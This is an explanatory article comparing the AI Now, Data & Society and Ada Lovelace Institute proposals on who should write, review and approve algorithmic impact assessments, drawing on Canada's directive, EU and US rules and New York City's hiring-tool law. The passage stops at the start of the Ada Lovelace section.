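# Who should conduct algorithmic impact assessments: the proposals of AI Now, Data &amp; Society and the Ada Lovelace Institute

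## What an algorithmic impact assessment is and who takes part in one

An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented examination of the effects an automated decision system may have on people and society. An organisation usually completes one before it uses the system. "Automated decision system" here means software that makes or informs decisions about people, together with its data and the people who use it. Examples include programs that estimate how likely a benefit claim is to be fraudulent and programs that screen job applicants. The assessment records what the system is for, whom it affects, what harm it could do and how the organisation plans to address that harm.

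An assessment goes further than testing whether the software is accurate. Police have arrested the wrong people after faulty facial recognition matches, but Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) points out that facial recognition can also do harm when it works as designed, for example by discouraging people from gathering in public. The report also separates impacts, which can be measured, from harms. If a hiring program has different error rates for men and women, the gap is an impact, and the harm is that a person unfairly misses out on a job. Somebody has to decide which harms to look for and how to turn them into measurements. Between 2018 and 2022, three policy institutes published differing proposals on who that should be, who should check the work and what say the public should have.

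### Origins in environmental law

Algorithmic impact assessments are modelled on the environmental impact statement. The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to prepare one before they take major actions that would significantly affect the "quality of the human environment". The agency has to describe the likely damage and compare its plan with alternatives, including doing nothing. It does not have to pick the least harmful option. The Supreme Court held in 1989, in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, that an agency may go ahead once it has properly examined the damage.

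Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) drew directly on this law in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the AI Now Institute's proposal. They concede that the statements have not solved environmental degradation, but credit them with making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informing the public about complicated science. A year earlier, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst had proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing, the use of software to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it.

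By then impact assessments had spread to other fields, including privacy and human rights. The most similar is the data protection impact assessment. European law requires public and private organisations to carry one out when their handling of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. If the risk remains high, the organisation must consult the data protection authority. But it does not have to publish the assessment, and Reisman and colleagues object that outside researchers have no built-in chance to examine the system and that the people affected have no procedure for challenging it.

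### Actors, forums and four different jobs

Much of the writing on algorithmic accountability borrows a definition from a 2007 article by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For an automated system, the actor is the organisation that builds or uses it, and the forum might be a regulator, a permitting agency, a court or a committee. A company that publishes a candid report about its own software has explained its conduct, but it has no forum if nobody can question it or make it change anything.

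"Conducting" an assessment can mean any of four jobs. The assessor, a person or firm, writes the document. A reviewer checks whether it is complete and whether the evidence supports it. A decision-maker approves the system, refuses it or demands changes. Others, usually people whom the system would affect, give evidence or opinions. One body can hold several of these jobs. When a government announces that "agencies will conduct impact assessments", it may mean that agency staff fill in a form for an outside regulator to judge, or that the same staff write, check and approve the whole assessment. An assessment written by the organisation that builds or uses the system is a self-assessment. External review means that people outside that organisation examine the system or its assessment.

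Public access means being able to read the assessment and its supporting documents, while public participation means taking part in the assessment itself, which can range from sending written comments to deliberating with the developers or sharing in the decision. Data & Society treats access as a precondition for consultation, since people can hardly comment on a plan they have not seen. But an agency can publish every document without consulting anyone. Publication may not even provide much access. US privacy impact assessments are public documents, and critics complain that lay readers cannot follow them.

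### An example: gas wells in Wyoming

Data & Society recounts a 2014 case that has all of these roles and is simpler because it involves no algorithm. Anadarko Petroleum wanted to build dozens of coalbed methane wells across 1,840 acres of northeastern Wyoming. It held a lease, but the land was federal, so it also needed a permit from the Bureau of Land Management, which manages such land. Its application triggered an environmental assessment.

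Anadarko, the actor, hired a firm called Big Horn Environmental Consultants as the assessor. The firm sent fieldworkers to record the condition of the air, soil and water, the presence of endangered and vulnerable species, and any historic or prehistoric remains. It then studied Anadarko's engineering plans, drawing on several decades of research on how gas development affects land. It graded each impact by severity, recommended ways to reduce it and noted the damage that nobody could fully undo. It also compared the plan with a smaller version that Anadarko supplied, and with building nothing.

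The Bureau was the forum. It reviewed the document and made the decision, so one body held two of the four jobs. It also released the document (public access) and opened a period in which anyone could comment on the wells or the assessment, though commenters had no vote (a modest form of public participation). The Bureau issued the permit after weighing energy production and economic activity against the protection of natural resources. Data & Society calls the document an environmental impact statement, but the Bureau titled it "Environmental Assessment", which in US practice is the shorter study an agency uses to find out whether it needs a full statement.

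The developer therefore chose the assessor, which gave the consultants a reason to go easy on the developer if they wanted more work from energy companies. The assessment's independence depended mainly on the Bureau, which did not work for Anadarko and could delay or reject the permit. But the Bureau was not a neutral judge of environmental harm, because it also had to consider domestic energy production.

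The assessor can also answer to the side that makes the decision. When the city council of Menlo Park, California, had to rule on a large property development in 2016, the city's own planners commissioned the consultants who estimated its effect on the budget.

### Canada's federal tool

Canada has the longest-running official impact assessment process for automated systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) described this federal process as the only one known to be operating at the time. The process then consisted of 60 questions, and departments had completed four assessments.

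The process is part of a Treasury Board directive that applies to systems departments have developed or bought since April 2020. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, the directive binds about 97 federal institutions. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces, national security systems or pure research. Its scope is otherwise wide, and includes even a program that only summarises a client's file for the officer who decides on eligibility. It also covers old-fashioned software with hand-written rules, provided the software replaces or assists human judgement.

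The department conducts the assessment itself. Under the April 2023 text of the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program that will use the system is responsible for completing and releasing the assessment. Officials fill in an online questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and the department publishes the second version. The 2023 revision made publication before launch a requirement, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

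As of May 2026 the questionnaire had 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk answers are worth up to 169 points and the mitigation answers up to 77. A project that earns 80% or more of the mitigation points has its risk score reduced by 15%. The result, as a percentage, places the system on one of four impact levels, which determines how much scrutiny it receives. The table combines the current rules on peer review with the approval and human-decision rules of the 2023 directive.

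| Impact level | Score | Peer review | Final decision about a client | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or none) | 0–25% | None | May be automatic | No special approval |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | At least one expert | May be automatic | No special approval |
| III (high) | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | Deputy head of the department |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | At least two experts, two independent reports | A human | Treasury Board |

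Officials' answers about mitigation can remove the requirement for a peer reviewer to check those answers. For example, a project with 48 risk points, or 28%, is on level II and needs a peer reviewer. If the answers earn the discount, the score falls to 40.8 points, or 24%, and the project drops to level I, where the directive does not require one. The instructions also tell officials who do not know an answer to select the option with the lowest score, so not knowing the answer to a risk question makes the system look safer.

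From level II upwards, reviewing is a separate job but not a wholly independent one, because under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* the department picks the reviewers and may pay them. Reviewers can come from other parts of government, universities, civil society groups or private firms. The guide lists payment for the review among possible conflicts of interest and advises departments to choose outside experts. Reviewers begin by checking the questionnaire against the evidence, and if they find discrepancies, they stop until the department has dealt with them. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary of it before launch.

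The decision, however, mostly stays within the department. The reviewers' report goes to the same assistant deputy minister who is responsible for the assessment, and the department may reject recommendations if it gives reasons. At level III, the head of the department gives the approval. Somebody outside the department has to agree only at level IV. In Bovens's terms, the department is the actor and, for most systems, also a large part of its own forum. The Treasury Board oversees compliance and can impose consequences.

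Canada does better on public access than on participation. Departments publish the results on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*, and they have added to the four assessments of early 2022. The immigration department released one in October 2022 for an analytics project on visitor records. The border agency released another in November 2024, for a "Remote Reporting" program, and updated it in February 2026. Its keywords include facial recognition. Consultation, by contrast, accounts for four questions and 10 of the 77 mitigation points, and the people consulted may be federal colleagues. A department that consulted nobody could still score 67 points, or 87%, and qualify for the discount.

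### Rules in the European Union and the United States

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a "fundamental rights impact assessment" from certain deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk AI system rather than develop it. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must notify a national market surveillance authority of the results, but nobody outside the organisation has to review or approve the assessment before the system goes into use. The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems, to December 2027 at the latest. In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires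 federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before they deploy "high-impact" AI, roughly AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to put this and other minimum practices in place. Someone who did not work on the system's development must review the assessment, but this can be a colleague in the same agency.

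### The three institutes

The AI Now Institute, founded at New York University in 2017, studies the social consequences of AI. In 2018 it proposed that public agencies assess their own systems and open them to outside researchers. Data & Society, an independent research institute also in New York, compared impact assessments from several other fields in 2021 and used them to identify the components that any algorithmic impact assessment would need. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which the Nuffield Foundation set up in London in 2018, published a detailed design in 2022 for a proposed assessment process for the NHS AI Lab, the health service's AI programme in England.

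## AI Now, 2018: public agencies assess themselves and outside researchers check

AI Now wrote its framework for public agencies such as police forces, school systems and welfare departments. The agency that wants an automated decision system assesses it, and outside researchers examine it after it goes into use. When Reisman and colleagues published the proposal in April 2018, few American agencies had to disclose anything about their systems, so the public depended on public records requests and on what journalists and researchers could uncover.

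### The steps in order

The process starts before the agency signs a contract, while the public and elected officials can still stop the system from being used. Agencies can build the assessment into their usual purchasing procedure, but they must do one however they acquire the system. A rule that applied only to ordinary city spending could miss cases like Seattle, where police obtained a surveillance drone through a federal grant, or New York and Los Angeles, where local police foundations have paid for surveillance technology.

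Before it makes a final decision, the agency publishes four things. It can release them together or one at a time, but the order is fixed:

1. its own definition of "automated decision system";
2. a description of each system it uses or plans to use, with the system's purpose, reach, internal rules and timetable;
3. a self-assessment, which looks for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities and explains how the agency will deal with them;
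4. a plan for giving outside researchers access once the system is running.

The definition comes first because it determines which systems the agency has to assess. Officials will end up assessing a spell-checker if it is too broad, and can leave out the software that assigns children to schools if it is too narrow. Even an agency that believes it has no such systems must publish its definition, so that outsiders can judge whether it is reasonable. Reisman and colleagues warn that the European Union's legal definition of profiling will not always be adequate, because it concerns the evaluation of individuals, but some predictive policing software scores places.

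The self-assessment needs enough detail for experts to scrutinise it, plus a summary in plain language. While writing it, the agency must consult the communities the system would affect and explain why the system will do them more good than harm. Officials can misjudge this. In Corpus Christi, Texas, officials assessing the environmental impact of a highway failed to anticipate that it would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood, and residents later reached a multi-million dollar settlement with the Federal Highway Administration.

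The public then has a period to comment, followed by a period to challenge the agency. People can object that the agency failed to disclose a system, let a vendor withhold too much as trade secrets, or overlooked an important harm. If the agency will not fix the problem, they can go to an oversight body or to court, and a successful challenge should be able to keep the system out of use. Reisman and colleagues fear that without this step, assessments could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget".

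The agency then renews the assessment on a regular schedule, such as every two years. If little has changed, a minimal update is enough, but the public still gets a new chance to comment and raise challenges.

Under this arrangement, the agency both writes the assessment and decides whether to use the system. The system doesn't need outside approval, unlike the gas wells in Wyoming, which the Bureau of Land Management had to approve. The oversight body or court becomes a forum only when somebody brings a complaint.

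### Why the agency does the assessment

Reisman and colleagues want agencies to write their own assessments partly because agencies know too little about the systems they use. Staff and students at the University of Maryland sent public records requests to all fifty states about software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Some officials in charge of the records did not know what a criminal justice algorithm was, and the students had to explain. An agency that has to assess a system before acquiring it must ask the vendor how the system works and what tests it has passed, so the agency's staff will know more the next time they buy one.

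The other reason is that the agency exercises power over people and has to answer to them, even if a vendor refuses to share information on grounds of confidentiality. Reisman and colleagues also expected that, under the requirement, companies that made their systems easy to study would have an advantage in winning public contracts, which could start "a race to the top" among vendors.

But an agency that wants a system has a motive to find it harmless, so the framework relies on outsiders to check the agency's assessment.

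### Why outsiders check it, and on what terms

Individuals cannot do the checking alone. Most lack the time, knowledge or money, and some harms are invisible in a single case, so someone has to be able to examine the whole set of decisions. Reisman and colleagues cite stop and frisk, the New York police practice of stopping and searching people on the street. The records as a whole showed that over 80% of those stopped were Black or Latino men, a discriminatory pattern that an explanation of one stop would not have exposed.

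The agency should give qualified researchers access soon after the system goes into use, for example within six months, and should keep that access open so they can monitor changes. Researchers will often need only the inputs, outputs and basic information about the algorithm, plus the training data or a record of past decisions. They may not need the source code. If the self-assessment is inadequate or leaves a particular risk unaddressed, researchers can use the comment period to ask for a review before launch.

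A public log would record who received access and why. Affected communities could suggest researchers they trusted and help choose the questions. The researchers would publish their findings openly, after a delay if necessary, and submit them to peer review. Vendors would have to waive trade secrecy at least for information about testing, validation and unequal effects on different groups. An agency should demand this waiver before it signs a contract, while it can still choose another vendor.

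Reisman and colleagues saw that monitoring government software without pay could become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and the communities working with them. Paying in-house auditors might not solve the problem, because they could adopt the interests of the organisation they were supposed to check. The report suggests that legislation could fund an independent, government-wide oversight body, similar to an inspector general's office, to support research and community involvement. Community review boards could help select and guide research proposals, and governments could set money aside for external auditors. The report offers these as options for each government to consider and proposes no budget, although the framework's outside checks depend on them.

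### New Orleans, step by step

In 2012 the data analysis company Palantir gave its platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made the city council less likely to notice it. A journalist revealed in February 2018 that the police had been using the platform for predictive policing, and the mayor's office let the contract expire.

The framework requires an assessment for donated systems as well as purchased ones. The police department would have had to publish a definition broad enough to include predictive policing, then disclose the Palantir system before adopting it, six years before the press revealed it. Officers would have had to consider in their self-assessment whether the software reinforced racial bias. Under the six-month timetable, outside researchers could have been testing for that bias within the system's first year. Residents and council members could have commented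 before launch and, if the department ignored them, gone to the oversight body or to court. Reisman and colleagues think the city might have rejected the system outright.

This assumes that the police would have disclosed the system. A department that leaves a system off its list also avoids the self-assessment and the comment period. Failure to disclose is a ground for challenge, but somebody has to discover the system first, as a reporter did in New Orleans.

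### Review after launch

The timing of outside review is the framework's main weakness. If an agency took six months to give researchers access to a system and they needed another six to study it, people would have lived with its decisions for a year before an independent report appeared. Because assessments are renewed every two years, the next scheduled period for challenge could be another year away.

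Reisman and colleagues can partly answer the objection by replying that comment and challenge both come before launch, and that outsiders can ask for an early review. Commenters can see that an assessment ignores a question, but they can hardly tell that a stated error rate is wrong if nobody outside the agency has tested the software. The framework does not guarantee that a request for early review will be granted. A refusal might give commenters grounds for a challenge, but they would then be arguing about a system they had been unable to examine.

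Researchers could often start sooner, since training data and records of past decisions usually exist before a system goes live. Some problems appear only in use, because judges or police officers may interpret a score in ways that no test predicted, so monitoring after launch would still be necessary. The framework would have been considerably stronger if it had required an independent review before launch, at least for the systems with the most serious effects. Canada's directive requires one from impact level II upwards, although the department chooses the reviewers.

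### New York's task force

New York City was already arguing about disclosure when the framework appeared. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) gives the history. It is a "shadow report", a review of an official process by outside groups. Rashida Richardson, AI Now's director of policy research, edited it for a coalition of researchers and civil rights organisations.

In August 2017 council member James Vacca introduced a bill that would have made city agencies publish the source code of their automated systems and let the public test them. City officials doubted that this was feasible and warned that people might "game" the systems. A later draft would have created a task force to recommend policies. It would also have required the mayor to publish a list of systems and their purposes, with either a plan for releasing technical information about them or a statement of what prevented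 its release. In December the council voted 47 to 0 for a version that kept the task force but required no disclosure. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped write AI Now's framework, joined the task force.

The task force struggled with the framework's first two steps, defining the systems and listing them, although it was not a trial of the framework. It spent the autumn and winter of 2018–19 mainly on defining "automated decision system". In April 2019 its chairs told the council that they still had no agreed definition and had not reviewed any of the city's systems. Members from outside government had repeatedly asked for examples, but the city did not plan to produce a list for them or for the public. AI Now compiled its own list from press reports and public documents.

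The public had little part in the process. At the first public forum, the chairs ended the comment session half an hour early, after people began asking about the lack of public education and engagement. The city never announced the summer's community meetings on the task force's website.

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) described its final recommendations as advisory, and they bound no agency. In WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force To Study How It Uses* (2019), Whittaker said that the report "could have been written without a task force convened". The mayor created the post of algorithms officer, which Richardson dismissed in Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) as an attempt to look as if the city had done something. Human Rights Watch (2019) pointed out that the police's investigative tools were exempt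 from the city's oversight.

Under the shadow report, agencies would still assess systems themselves before acquiring them and invite comments, but they would now have to respond to those comments before publishing the final version. Richardson supplied one definition of the systems covered for the whole city, instead of leaving each agency to write its own. The report also asked agencies to keep a public record of the systems they excluded, with reasons, so that people could dispute the exclusions.

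It also asked for much stronger outside powers. A permanent independent body would enforce the rules against agencies, and any public body reviewing these systems could demand information about them. That power would have helped in New Orleans, where nobody outside the police knew what to ask for. The city could make some of an agency's funding depend on external audits. To deal with the unfunded tax, it would pay outside participants or help them with costs such as childcare.

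Affected communities would also have a "meaningful opportunity to reject" a system during periodic reviews. If a system caused harm or disproportionately burdened a protected group, the agency would have to stop using it immediately, as long as a comparable manual process was available. The 2018 framework had left people to argue their case before an oversight body or a court. New York's experience is evidence of the problems the coalition's recommendations address, but it doesn't show whether the recommendations would work.

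### What governments adopted

By 2021 there were enough policies to compare. Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership's *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021) drew on a database of more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments, and on interviews with officials and civil society groups in places including Canada, Chile, the Netherlands and New York. (The Open Government Partnership is an international organisation through which governments make commitments to greater openness.)

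Most of the impact assessments then in use were internal self-assessments. Agencies often did not publish them, and most had not substantially involved affected communities. Audits of public systems were still mostly occasional, such as those by the state auditors of Sweden, the Netherlands and France. Governments had largely adopted the self-assessment in AI Now's framework but neglected the outside checks. The study covers mainly Europe and North America, but it is the best evidence on how the 2018 idea fared in its first three years. According to Computer Weekly, the study urged governments to make meaningful public participation a core goal of these policies.

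### AI Now's change of emphasis

The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023), subtitled "Moving Beyond Audits", is far less hopeful about this kind of oversight. It groups together audits, impact assessments and researchers' access to data, and argues that these policies regulate procedure. A company can complete every required check, treat the expense as a cost of doing business and leave its business model unchanged. AI Now preferred "bright-line" rules, which forbid or require something outright.

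The essay distinguishes audits by who performs them. A company's own staff carry out first-party audits, contractors carry out second-party audits, and journalists or researchers with no contract with the company carry out third-party audits. AI Now Institute credited third-party audits, such as the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of software used in criminal sentencing, with drawing attention to serious harms. But it saw a growing industry selling audits without agreed standards for what counts as harm. In-house teams were also at risk of being cut. Twitter dissolved its ethics team after Elon Musk's takeover, and Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in March 2023.

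The concern that outside researchers would have to do this work unfunded came up again, this time as a central objection. Mandatory data access assumes that plenty of researchers have the time and money to use it, and it shifts the work of finding harm from companies to people with far fewer resources. It also lets companies act as gatekeepers by deciding who counts as a researcher or demanding to see findings before publication. Consulting affected communities does not necessarily help, because companies can present participation as if it were democratic control.

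In 2023 AI Now still supported independent research, and asked for legal protection for researchers and money for communities to document harms themselves. It no longer expected assessment and access to be the main remedy. It was also no longer optimistic about vendors, because the companies that were supposed to compete on openness were now building and licensing the auditing tools. But AI Now was arguing mainly about large technology firms, so it did not directly withdraw its advice to public agencies. A welfare department that assesses software it has bought has different incentives from a company that assesses its own product, even if both would prefer a favourable result.

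AI Now's recent statements are also mostly about companies. AI Now says its co-executive director, Amba Kak, testified to a House committee in May 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI enforcement. According to AI Now's *Related Press* page, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argued in *Nature* in September 2026 that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as airlines and banks do. Earlier that month, Khlaaf had said that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. In October 2026 a colleague, Alli Finn, criticised a proposed climate pledge on AI that would let its signatories choose their own measures, saying they could not be trusted to assess themselves.

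## Data &amp; Society, 2021: no accountability without an outside body that can judge

Three years after AI Now published its framework, Emanuel Moss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Ranjit Singh, Madeleine Clare Elish and Jacob Metcalf asked more generally, in their Data & Society report *Assembling Accountability*, what makes an organisation answer for the harm its systems do. They compared five established kinds of impact assessment, using histories, legislation and finished reports. They concluded that an assessment holds nobody to account unless a separate body can judge it and demand changes.

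### Five kinds of assessment, ten components

The five assessments are fiscal (like the one in Menlo Park), environmental, human rights, data protection and privacy. Companies commission human rights assessments, usually after something has gone wrong. US federal agencies complete privacy assessments when a new system collects information that identifies people.

| Assessment | Who writes it | Who can judge it | Public access | Public consultation |
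|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal | City planners, a policy institute or consultants | Voters, at the next election | Usually on the public record | Optional interviews |
| Environmental | Usually consultants | The agency that issues the permit | Required | Required |
| Human rights | Consultants | The company that commissioned it | The company decides | Optional interviews |
| Data protection | Usually the organisation's own staff | The national data protection authority | The organisation decides | Required, with no stated goal |
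| Privacy | The agency's own officials | No distinct body | Required | Required, with no stated goal |

Only the environmental and data protection assessments have an outside body with clear legal powers over the organisation, and the data protection authority does not see every assessment.

Data & Society found the same ten components in all five: a source of legitimacy, such as a law; an actor and a forum; an event that triggers the assessment; a time frame; public access; public consultation; a method; assessors; the impacts they measure; and the underlying harms, with some means of redress. Each component has "failure modes", ways it can exist on paper but do little for the people affected.

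### How an assessment can miss the harm

People choose what an assessment measures, and they can choose badly. For example, the vendor of a hiring tool could equalise the tool's error rates for men and women, but it could still reject good applicants for reasons unrelated to the work.

The gap between impacts and harms was much wider in Myanmar. In 2018, after more than half a million Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh, Facebook hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to study the company's part in the violence. The consultants interviewed about 60 people in Myanmar as well as Facebook staff. In their report, which Facebook published, they described damage to rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. But Data & Society points out that they never used the word "refugee" or a synonym, and did not directly acknowledge the genocide. No outside body could send the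 report back or order a remedy.

Who takes part also affects what an assessment finds. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, adopted software that scores calls about suspected child abuse. The score estimates how likely the child is to be the subject of a major abuse investigation or enter foster care within a year. The policy researcher Alexandra Chouldechova led an audit of whether the predictions were equally accurate for different groups. The ethicists Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill assumed that families would experience the county's intervention mainly as support. Virginia Eubanks talked to families and found a problem that an audit of accuracy alone would have missed. Some families avoided asking for help because each contact with the county created a record that could raise their score.

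Data & Society considers the county's process exemplary, which makes the disagreement more troubling. Nobody had the authority to weigh the three kinds of evidence together and decide what the county should change. The authors argue that an effect counts as an impact only once somebody has to answer for it, so the choice of who answers to whom also affects what gets measured.

### Why a voluntary audit is not accountability

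In Bovens's terms, a company that audits itself voluntarily is both actor and forum, since it decides what to examine and what to do about the results. Data & Society acknowledges that such audits have important effects but says they don't amount to accountability. Hiring outsiders doesn't solve the problem if, as with Facebook, the company alone decides how to respond.

An external forum can still lack the power to require changes, and the authors call this a "toothless forum". A forum that has this power can also give it away, as when regulators order companies to demonstrate compliance but let them choose how. The companies then define what counts as an adequate assessment and can satisfy the regulator with a superficial checklist.

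Third-party auditors have no contract with the company and usually see only a system's outputs. ProPublica had to investigate sentencing software using historical records from Broward County, Florida, and the Gender Shades project tested commercial facial recognition services on a specially constructed set of faces. Such audits can embarrass a company into making changes, but the company has no duty to respond and can rebut them with design details the auditors never saw. Data & Society calls this kind of audit a forum without an actor. Second-party auditors, whom the company hires, can look inside the system but answer mainly to their client, so Data & Society calls their audits an actor without a forum.

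In a first-party audit, staff measure a product against the company's own targets. The authors still expect the records of these audits to make up much of any formal impact assessment. They would let the developer do a large share of the work, as long as somebody else judges it.

### Assessors and the public

Data & Society defines assessors as distinct from both the actor and the forum. This is mostly an ideal, since an organisation's own staff usually write privacy and data protection assessments. Outside assessors may lack expertise or have to work from estimates because a company withholds proprietary information. Data & Society suggests paying assessors from other sources, such as pooled funds, to reduce the conflict of interest that the consultants in Wyoming had, but does not work out a scheme.

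Secrecy can undermine public access, and even when documents are public, someone has to keep explaining them to lay readers. Even where the law requires consultation, officials may ignore the comments they collect, and the people at greatest risk may not have time to take part or know that the process exists. Consultation becomes exploitative when an organisation uses people's time and knowledge to improve its project and gives them nothing in return. Data & Society's report calls for organisations to recognise this work and, in some cases, pay for it.

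Outsiders sometimes influence a system without being asked to assess it. After Germany's public health authority announced a COVID-19 contact-tracing app in April 2020, an interest group of computer professionals published its own data protection assessment of the app, and scientists criticised the plan in an open letter. The authority then changed how the app would handle data. But the project drew national attention, and few automated systems attract so many expert volunteers.

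### The laws and proposals of 2021

Data & Society compared the existing and proposed rules and found that none dealt adequately with all ten components. Under the rules for public agencies, including AI Now's framework and Canada's directive, the forum was mostly the democratic process, meaning elections, public comments and lawsuits. Data & Society thought this could make government less secretive but would not necessarily prevent harms such as racial bias in policing. It also doubted that Canada's questionnaire could serve as a forum, because officials described their own systems and did not have to show how they reached their answers. Canada's defence department had decided that a tool for increasing diversity in hiring needed no assessment because the tool did not make the final decision.

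The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill in the US Congress, would have made large companies assess systems in areas such as lending, housing and medicine. A federal regulator would have been the outside body that could judge the assessments, but companies could have kept them private. The EU's draft AI Act of April 2021 relied largely on developers to attest to their own compliance and gave the public few chances to contest a system's purpose. Data & Society thought the draft had more in common with industrial safety rules than with impact assessment. Legislators later added a fundamental rights impact assessment to the Act.

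### No template for legislators

The authors find gaps in every arrangement and decline to propose one of their own. They argue that no single process will suit every application, and that the people affected need a say in the design. Experts who fix the list of impacts in advance are likely to leave out harms they have never experienced. The authors also note that environmental assessment took shape over decades of litigation, legislation and research.

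This is a good argument against a universal questionnaire, but a legislator still has to write a law. Environmental assessment began with a statute, and people could refine it through lawsuits because the statute gave them grounds to sue. Data & Society lists vague laws among the failure modes, yet it leaves open whether government should be able to order changes to a private company's system, whether public and private systems need the same rules, and how independent auditors should be paid. A law could reasonably leave the choice of measures to later consultation, but if it does not name a forum and give that forum power, the companies under assessment will probably settle the open questions themselves.

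### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City has since tried to require independence by law. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) requires employers that use certain software in hiring or promotion to hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results and notify applicants. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment on the draft rules, described the law as one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit.

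Local Law 144 requires an audit rather than an impact assessment. The auditor calculates whether a tool favours some racial groups or one sex, but does not have to consider age, disability or whether the employer should use the tool at all. The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares one group's selection rate with that of the most-selected group. If 40% of men and 28% of women pass a screening, the ratio for women is 28 ÷ 40, or 0.7. In US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

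The law took effect in July 2023, and Metcalf worked on two studies of its early results. In one, *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 Cornell University students to search employers' websites as job applicants might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Across 391 employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

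These counts do not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only software whose output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions, and employers judge for themselves whether their software qualifies. Two firms can use the same product and have different obligations. Someone who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ elsewhere in the job market.

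The audits that employers did publish were suspiciously favourable, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Withholding an audit can make financial sense. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer much more.

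The auditors' accounts come from the other study, *Auditing Work* (2024), a joint project of Data & Society and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. They also analysed 46 public comments on the draft rules and found that vendors had lobbied for narrower definitions and more control over the audits. Not every firm with a published audit agreed to take part, so the interviews may not represent the whole industry.

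The law bars auditors from having a financial interest in the employer or the tool, but only partly defines "independent". Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit. Many auditors already had a relationship with the client, and some also sold advice on preparing for the audit or fixing the problems it found. Interviewees disagreed about whether this compromised the auditors. One argued that working closely with clients improved their data and therefore the audit, while others thought an auditor should give no advice.

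Even a properly independent auditor could struggle to get data, because the law places duties on employers, but vendors often hold the records. One client had no information on applicants' gender and assumed an even split. Groves and colleagues recommend placing duties on vendors as well, defining the covered tools more clearly, setting standards for auditors and guaranteeing them access to data. They also want a regulator to keep all the audits in one public repository.

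The law has had some effect. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had chosen not to use such tools for jobs in New York, and some auditors said the process had made their clients think harder about how they used AI. Neither study could establish whether the law had reduced discrimination.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. City officials had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

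New York's experience supports the 2021 argument that independent assessors are not enough without a forum that can investigate and impose consequences. It does not show how much a stronger forum would achieve by itself, because the narrow definition of the tools and the lack of duties on vendors also weakened Local Law 144. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better enforcement could catch employers that ignore the law, but the law would still not require an employer that publishes a bad result to fix the tool.

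## Ada Lovelace Institute, 2022: developers, patients and an NHS committee share the work

Under the Ada Lovelace Institute's 2022 design for the NHS AI Lab, developers who want NHS medical images to build or test AI must first complete an impact assessment. A data access committee can refuse them the images if the assessment is poor. The Institute wanted a forum that could withhold something developers need, a power that New York's hiring law does not provide.

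### A platform that did not yet exist

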